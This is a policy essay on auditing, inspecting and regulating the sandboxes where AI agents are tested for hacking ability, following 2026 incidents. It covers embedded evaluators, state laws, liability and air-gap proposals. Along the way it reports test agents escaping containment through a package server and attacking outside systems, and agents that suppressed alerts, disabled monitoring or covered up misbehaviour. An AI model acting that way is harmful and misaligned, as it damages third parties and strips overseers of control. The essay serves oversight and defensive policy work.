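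Auditors can use logs to check whether earlier runs went wrong, but a random sample will usually miss rare events. Irregular put its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, a sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one incident, and an auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. Auditors would do better to search all the network records for connections to public addresses and read those runs in full.

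The auditor also has to confirm that agents could not have altered the records. METR's *Updates* lists an October post arguing that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up misbehaviour.

A shutdown rehearsal tests the staff as well as the software. The auditor could make a harmless but forbidden connection at three in the morning, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they take to notice it, decide what to do and stop every process. A successful rehearsal shows that the arrangements worked on that shift, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real emergency, when a team may be reluctant to abandon an expensive run.

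Auditors can interview staff to understand decisions that leave little trace in the logs, such as the advice to let OpenAI's June run continue. They can ask several people separately who has the authority to stop a run, and treat conflicting answers as a finding. Staff may forget things or protect themselves, so auditors should compare what they say with the records.

Employees also need to feel free to talk to auditors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. The same month, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes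 this, but whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious.

### Why a certificate ages quickly

In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and published a summary on 22 October. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the current system.

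More frequent tests help. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But if a test environment changes weekly, quarterly testing still leaves about a dozen untested versions between one test and the next.

A certificate would last longer if it covered one exact configuration and the process for changing it. The auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the approved settings and check that runs cannot start with different ones. Automated checks could approve small changes, but a new outside connection or a rebuilt shared server would require another attempt to break out. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have relied on an earlier certificate when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

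### The arrangements so far

#### Reviews after the fact

METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face intrusion showed that outsiders can reconstruct agents' behaviour from detailed records. The review did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it was not an audit of the sandbox. In early October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By 5 November, METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no review of the break-ins.

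Outside auditors who review a risk report mostly check what is written in it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed whether an Anthropic report gave enough information to support its main claims. The report relied substantially on internal evidence that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the full evidence. This kind of review can expose a weak argument for a sandbox's safety, but it cannot confirm that a model is unable to get out of the sandbox.

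#### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match the pledge.

By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. The company can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms would allow an audit of a test environment, but nobody has announced one.

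METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. An evaluator at the lowest level carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such arrangements, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. This rule is sensible because a consultant who writes a harsh report could lose other business worth much more than the fee for the report.

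#### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may assess the monitoring again if the two sides agree on the scope.
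- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful subjects, but none of the descriptions includes checking the network isolation of a cyber test. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents but got a narrower assignment. The evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's Slack workspace, where staff might discuss an alert before anyone writes a formal report. Judging by the published terms, Thezvi is right that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge.

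Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

#### The White House accord

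Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The accord calls for each company to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the controls should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, so a test sandbox falls within the accord's purpose. But the accord doesn't set a common method or appoint a common auditor, and it leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. It also doesn't define independence or say who is qualified to assess the companies, as Desai points out. Her company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules,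 but she is right about the omission. Two companies could both claim to comply even if one had thoroughly tested whether its sandbox could be escaped and the other had only had a consultant read its policies.

OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The accord is not law, so nobody can force OpenAI to do more.

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must assess both the company's compliance and its internal controls.

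The law gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, as Wilson Sonsini notes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that an auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result.

The public gets much less. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. According to DLA Piper (2026), the state has no explicit right to an unredacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million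 for later ones.

The audit's main weakness for test environments is that it checks developers against their own safety frameworks. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for catastrophic risks. If those protocols don't mention outgoing traffic from tests, an auditor could report full compliance at a company whose sandbox is open to the internet. Also, only developers must be audited, so an evaluator such as Irregular would not need its own audit.

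#### California

On 9 September, California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. A June version of AB 1405, summarised by CalMatters, barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from taking on an audit if their interests could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

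Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. MLex (2026) calls them a first step towards the infrastructure for later audit requirements. They could still help Illinois, since a developer looking for an auditor in 2028 could choose one from California's register.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Independence | Legal force and position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
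| Reviews by METR and Redwood | A known incident, a monitoring system or a risk report | Differs each time; the developer has to agree | METR says it takes no money from developers | None; several reviews published |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Risks, incidents and practices | Three levels, the highest close to an employee's | Anthropic chooses them and pays some of them | Voluntary; METR has been inside since October |
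| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Training, alignment tests and models' internal workings, possibly monitoring | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI chooses them and agrees the scope | Voluntary; agreements signed on 16 November |
| White House accord | Controls, monitoring and detection | Not specified | Not defined | Voluntary; no common audit standard |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's framework, and internal controls | All reasonably necessary material | No other financial interest; fee unrelated to the result | Binding; audits start in 2028 |
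| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessments of AI systems, and a register of auditors | Depends on the audit | Conflict-of-interest rules | Signed; no apparent duty to hire an auditor |

### Checking the evaluators

Outside evaluators need checking too, because they run powerful models in their own environments. They are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

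METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes several layers of defence. Staff can use most services only from approved devices, a separate check authorises every request to a model, and researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. These measures restrict who can use a model but do not limit what an agent can reach during an authorised test.

#### RUSI's framework

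The most detailed proposal for secure outside access, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), has much the same gap. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published it in May with support from Google.

The paper describes three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator can send a model questions and see its answers. The second adds partial access to its internal workings, and may allow the evaluator to train it further. The third provides everything, including the weights and training data. Deeper access allows a more accurate assessment but creates more security risk, so the paper compares types of access with seven risks:

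- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- compromised credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

It then proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both. An auditor could use this list to check that an evaluator's access expires on time and covers no more than the test requires.

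However, the access levels are a poor guide to the danger a test poses to outsiders, because even an evaluator with the least access to a model can connect it to hacking tools and the open internet. Evaluators need a second scale for what the agent can reach. A test with safeguards off should have to meet the strictest level on that scale, however little of the model the evaluator can see.

Evaluators also need to keep their test problems secret, because a developer that sees them could train a model on them. This makes evaluators wary of running tests on the developer's machines. *Position* (2025) argues that external evaluation has to protect both sides' confidential information, and considers using cryptography and specialised hardware to do this. Such protection could make it easier to run an evaluator's cyber range on a developer's isolated cluster.

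#### Contracts that cover past tests

SC Media's contract proposal starts with a dated record of every run, to make it possible to warn clients later. The record would include the environment version, the network rules in force, the targets, the state of the model's safeguards and whether the run shared services with other customers.

If a configuration later turned out to be unsafe, the client could ask the evaluator to check whether any of the client's runs had used it. The evaluator would have to give the client the affected run numbers and dates, and say which control had failed, whether any traffic had reached outside networks and what evidence it had yet to examine. To limit the number of notices, the evaluator would have to warn clients only about serious faults in systems that their runs had used.

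This is probably the easiest improvement to make, because evaluators and clients can agree on it without waiting for a law. It would help small clients most, since they have less influence over an evaluator than a large AI developer does. But it works only if the evaluator keeps the records long enough, and it doesn't help a website owner who has no contract with either party.

### Objections to relying on auditors

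#### Who pays

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even where the law bans fees tied to results, as it does in Illinois. METR avoids direct payment. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR relies on donations and raised $71 million in six months, but that the companies it assesses give it free use of their models. Some of its staff used to work for those companies, and critics including David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, have questioned its links to Anthropic.

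One alternative is to use research centres that the government already funds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes them as assessors in a federal programme for measuring models' cyber capabilities, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers' money. The centres could also audit sandboxes. If developers have to pay for audits, it would be better for a regulator or industry fund to collect the money and assign the auditor.

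#### Too few qualified people

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois's delay leaves about a year and a half to build expertise.

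The shortage of experts is less serious for sandboxes than for alignment. Many security professionals already know how to check network rules and break out of virtual machines, while few people can judge whether training has made a model deceptive. Mixed teams would let the scarce experts cover more audits, and Desai also thinks audits need both technical evaluators and people experienced in checking controls.

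#### Access that creates risk

Each outsider with a login gives hackers one more person to target, and companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. In the pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used company computers that never left the premises. This protects secrets but makes the review somewhat less independent, because the company can see much of what the evaluators are doing.

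An audit of containment needs less sensitive access than most other reviews. The auditor has to inspect the network, the logs and the stop system but doesn't need the weights or the model's design, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an audit.

#### No agreed standard

According to a California Legislature analysis, opponents of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill premature in 2025 because comprehensive standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist. That argument has been weaker since October 2026. Auditors can now start from the US agencies' ten practices, but they would have to turn the vaguer ones into exact tests.

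Auditors do not have to promise the same certainty every time. Financial auditors already distinguish limited assurance, which rests mainly on questions and analysis, from reasonable assurance, which requires more evidence. Audits of test environments could use three grades:

| Grade | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | Failure it would probably have caught in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
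| Basic | Reads the rules and settings, and interviews staff | The design is sound on paper | UK AISI's deliberate internet access |
| Tested | Also tries to break out of one exact configuration, searches logs and rehearses a shutdown | The controls worked on the dates of the tests | The live connection in Irregular's tests |
| Continuous | Also sees changes as they happen and can test without notice | The controls kept working as the environment changed | OpenAI's restart on a rebuilt server |

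A basic audit may be enough for a model that only answers quiz questions. Tests that run the strongest hacking models without safeguards should require the continuous grade of audit, even if auditors can cover only a few such programmes at first.

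## What can governments order or inspect today?

Outside auditors need the company's permission, at least until Illinois's audits begin. Governments have compulsory powers, but few apply well to test environments. In the United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia, no official has a general right to enter a test environment or to stop a test because it endangers outsiders. Officials can demand documents after something has gone wrong, and a court can order a company to change its practices. As of early December 2026, no government appeared to have inspected the test environment involved in any of the year's incidents or ordered a developer to stop a test.

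| Jurisdiction | May officials inspect a test environment? | May they order a test stopped? | Have they done either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general right; agencies can demand documents and testimony, and the FBI can search with a warrant | Only through existing consumer or criminal law, usually with a court's help | Document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California | Through subpoenas and, in a lawsuit, discovery | A court can, if the state wins an injunction | Subpoena in October and lawsuit in November; no ruling yet |
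| European Union | The Commission can demand information and access to a model, but these powers don't include entering premises | It can order safeguards or take a model off the market; its power over tests before release is doubtful | No public case |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI cannot; the data-protection regulator and police can in some cases | UK AISI can stop only its own tests | UK AISI ended its own runs in July |
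| Australia | Parliament can call for witnesses and documents | No general power | Hearings only |

### The United States

#### Voluntary testing before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs national security agencies to build classified benchmarks for hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The NSA's director decides which models reach a secret threshold. The government then asks developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they go to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

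A developer can refuse. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order concerns what a model can do, so a government tester could find that a model has dangerous hacking abilities without inspecting the developer's sandbox.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline. The White House has not published the framework. A Semafor columnist argues that the secrecy is justified because the tests give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, but not the rules for running the tests. Disclosing who can stop a run, or whether the test range has internet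 access, would reveal little about any model.

Timing is a bigger problem, because a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view, as well as public releases.

CAISI also tests models by agreement and has no power to inspect developers or give them orders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require developers to report their security measures and safety-test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

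A bill introduced on 10 November, the American AI Security Act, would make NSA review compulsory. Developers would have to hand over covered models and information about their safety tests, and the NSA would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30 more. But the review would still only have to happen before release, so a developer could run months of risky tests first.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

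The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further than any other federal agency. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC is asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Curi's source said that the FTC also planned to compel senior executives to answer questions and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. That could bring evaluators such as Irregular into the investigation.

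These demands can uncover what a company knew, but they don't let FTC staff enter a data centre. To stop a dangerous practice, the agency would need a court injunction or an order won through its own hearings. Companies often settle instead. The FTC's data-security settlements commonly require a security programme with regular outside assessments, and a settlement with OpenAI could extend such a programme to its test environments.

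The FTC would first have to fit the incidents into consumer law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face's users might count as consumers, but it is hard to call the maintainer of a small open-source project a consumer of the company whose agent attacked the project. A deception case may be easier, since the FTC would only have to show that a company misled its customers about how safely it tests. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson took a broader view in September, suggesting that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

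#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the proper federal role. Under its charter, it must also review how companies report hacks and recommend stronger federal responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force is therefore a coordinating body whose members get their legal powers from the agencies they run.

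A few days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the Force announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to notify those affected immediately and fix the problem. A task force cannot bind private companies without a statute, though few developers would want to ignore a body that includes the head of the FTC. In December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed on dates for their outside auditors and internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

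#### Congress

Congress can compel testimony and documents but cannot order a company to stop a test. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September asking for documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that he wanted to go beyond METR's review, which had not established when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. Hawley would need a subpoena to force OpenAI to comply with his letter.

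More subpoenas are likely in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It also describes a proposal from the Leadership Now Project, a business group, to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power might not cover testing.

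#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the closest any government has come to ordering changes in a test environment. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" to test models it knew to be dangerous. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safety, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as pollution.

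For either claim, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct was misleading, unfair or unreasonably dangerous, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone there wanted to hack Hugging Face. He can use the company's own records as evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

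The fines may be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted every loss of control as one violation, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe about $400,000 in total, though courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger sums. The injunction matters more, because a judge could require specific controls and punish OpenAI for ignoring them. To get an injunction, the state has to show a continuing danger. Bonta points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

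The case could also lead to the first compulsory inspection of a test environment. During discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other, California's rules let a party ask to examine and test an opponent's property and electronic records. If OpenAI objected, a judge would decide what the state's experts could examine and test.

OpenAI replies that the state singled it out to sue over a problem every major developer has found. That complaint is fair, but other developers' failures don't make OpenAI's test environment safer. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

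### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These rules impose security duties on developers of the most capable models, and the Commission can demand documents showing how developers meet them. It can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through the developer's interface or to the source code.

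If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market. These rules do not allow it to search a developer's premises, and most of the relevant equipment of the main American developers is outside the EU anyway.

The exclusion for testing before release weakens all this. The Commission could ask how OpenAI secures a model already on sale in Europe, and it would be sensible to ask about the systems where OpenAI tests that model too. But OpenAI could refuse to answer questions about an unreleased research model. The Act's exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and a court might not apply it to an agent that escaped from a laboratory.

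National data-protection authorities can enter premises and ban the processing of personal data. They could use these powers if a test agent copied Europeans' records, but could easily do so only at a test site in Europe. Neither they nor the Commission appears to have announced an inspection or a stop order over the 2026 incidents.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

UK AISI has no statutory powers, and its voluntary agreements with developers came under strain in September. The Indian Express cites reports from that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter published the same month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

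In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December the institute had also tested two of OpenAI's newest models on its Zero Energy range, so it still had some access. But it had no legal means of regaining access if a company or the White House refused.

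Other British bodies have narrower powers. The data-protection regulator can inspect a company that handles personal data, with a warrant if necessary, and can order it to stop unlawful processing. Police can search premises if they have grounds to suspect a crime. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government's update on its AI plans had listed no bill on frontier models.

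After the Medicare breach, Australia had to rely on questions at a parliamentary inquiry. Parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against executives in San Francisco. Ministers' emergency powers over critical infrastructure in Australia can help protect a government website, but they don't extend to an American research cluster. The legislation planned for 2027 will also be hard to enforce overseas unless it ties duties to something Australia controls, such as permission to sell AI services in the country.

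### Is it a crime if nobody meant to hack?

Prosecutors can also seek a warrant to search a company if they suspect a crime. But the main computer-crime laws in the United States and Europe depend on what a person intended or knew, and an AI agent is not a legal person.

#### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Separate offences cover damage, and they require the person to have intended either the damage or the unauthorised access. If the person intended the access, carelessness about the damage can be enough.

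The first well-known case under the Act also involved a program whose author lost control of it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had expected and crippled thousands of machines. Morris argued that he had not intended the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the worm to enter computers he had no right to use.

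The case shows that a defendant can't escape liability just because a program did the work. It also shows that prosecutors would lack proof of intent against most testers. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular meant to enter a stranger's computer. OpenAI told its agents to attack targets that it controlled, and Irregular's engineers thought their target was fictional.

Prosecutors would have a better argument if staff carried on despite knowing that agents were breaking into outside systems. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Whether staff ignored the signs or missed them could decide a criminal case, because a person who misses a warning has no guilty knowledge. Even staff who recognised a serious risk may not have intended the result.

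#### The British law

Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that one knows is unauthorised. Starting an agent could count as causing a computer to perform a function. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer, so an operator who deliberately let an agent break into strangers' computers could not use as a defence that they didn't know which ones it would target.

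An operator who believes that the agent will attack only a simulation lacks the knowledge that the offence requires. The Act's more serious offences cover people who are reckless about damage, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. UK AISI's decision to leave internet access open therefore looks like poor risk management rather than a crime, at least on the published facts.

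#### What lawyers and officials think

Lawyers disagree about how much a company's knowledge of the danger should count toward its legal responsibility. In Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible because the danger was obvious, even if the owner never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone. Other legal experts in the article expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden, because no evidence suggests that the companies designed their models to hack other networks. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) finds no clear-cut answer in existing law.

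Nelson's analogy describes negligence well, and civil courts usually handle negligence. The sceptics are talking about crime, so their view conflicts with Nelson's less than it seems to.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested the bureau would focus on people who build models in order to commit crimes. Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Nobody intended any misuse in the 2026 test failures, so a policy aimed at bad actors would not cover them.

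### Civil liability as the alternative

A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, but would have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the loss. In the July attack, there is strong evidence that precautions were inadequate, because staff had let the June run continue after an alert. Foreseeability should not be hard to prove either, since OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to Bonta's suit as reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

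Expectations of reasonable conduct are becoming clearer. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments such as the White House accord can shape them over time, even for companies that did not sign. A tester that leaves outgoing traffic open in 2027 will find it harder to claim that the danger was not known.

In American courts, victims of a break-in who sue for negligence often cannot recover purely financial losses from a party they have no contract with. Most of the cost of a break-in is this kind of loss, because it goes to investigation and repair. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue, but they have to prove the same intentional violation as a prosecutor, and they cannot use the Act to sue over negligently designed software.

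A stricter rule, known as strict liability, would make testers pay for any harm their agents do to outsiders, however careful the testers were. The common law already applies this rule to owners of wild animals such as tigers. It suits tests with safeguards off, because the tester chooses to impose a risk on people who have no say in it. Victims would also not have to prove what went wrong inside the tester's sandbox.

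Jay Clayton, Trump's AI czar, thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But product liability is poorly suited to tests of unreleased models, because it covers defective products that a company has already put on the market.

Lawsuits also come after the damage, and the victim has to know whom to sue. A small website owner may never find out, or may have lost too little to justify paying a lawyer. Liability gives a wealthy developer a reason to be careful, but it can't replace someone with the power to check the network before the agents start.

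### Should the state do the testing?

Unlike private testers, government testers can use classified facilities and knowledge of real attacks, and their staff with security clearances can judge whether a model's discovery would threaten a power grid or a weapons system. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations have neither the capacity nor the clearances to replace the government. A state laboratory also doesn't need fees from the developers whose models it tests.

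A government-run test can still be unsafe. UK AISI had expert staff, easy access to advice from the country's cyber security agency and no commercial deadline, but it still left outsiders exposed in July. Victims may also find it harder to sue a government than a company. The US federal government is immune from many claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, which might include a decision to test a model with internet access.

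#### Money and independence

CAISI shows how weak a government tester can be. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has stopped publishing its research on models. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and outsiders will not be able to tell whether findings have changed unless the centre publishes them.

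The NSA has far more resources, but the Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Its plan to use federally funded research centres as assessors would leave the final decision with cleared agencies.

#### Testing partners and policing them

A tester that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that grant it. UK AISI has not obviously given in to that pressure. In October, while its access to the newest American models was in doubt, it published an unflattering analysis of Mythos 5. But it has never had to order a developer to shut down a cluster, which is harder than publishing a critical finding about a model.

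Regulators have had conflicts like this before. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. Clayton has cited aviation as a model for AI, saying that the government promoted flying and safety "at the same time". But in 1996, after the ValuJet crash in Florida, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the aviation regulator's duties.

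A cleaner arrangement would give UK AISI or CAISI a legal right to test models, and leave inspections and stop orders to a separate regulator. The testers could share technical findings with the regulator but would not decide penalties. The regulator would also have to inspect the government's own test environments.

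## How could a law require an air gap or an equivalent?

Governments have no general right to inspect a test environment before a test starts, so a law requiring isolation would have to create that power as well as set the standard. One possible standard comes from *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published in October, which recommends that organisations developing, deploying or testing models with hacking abilities "initially default to airgapping" them. The letter had 499 signatories by 19 October, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

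The scientists define airgapping as disconnecting from the internet. A law would need a tighter definition, because OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection in July 2026, but agents got out through a package server that had one. For models that stay connected, the scientists want an international body to set standards and track containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

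### What other groups propose

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, would base new rules on established security practice. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, want legislation to close the gaps that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. They are concerned with tests and tasks highly likely to cause harm, and they believe stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face intrusion. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, add that developers discovered most of the incidents late because they monitored their tests poorly. "Unreasonable risk" is a flexible standard, but in an ordinary lawsuit a court applies it only after the damage has occurred.

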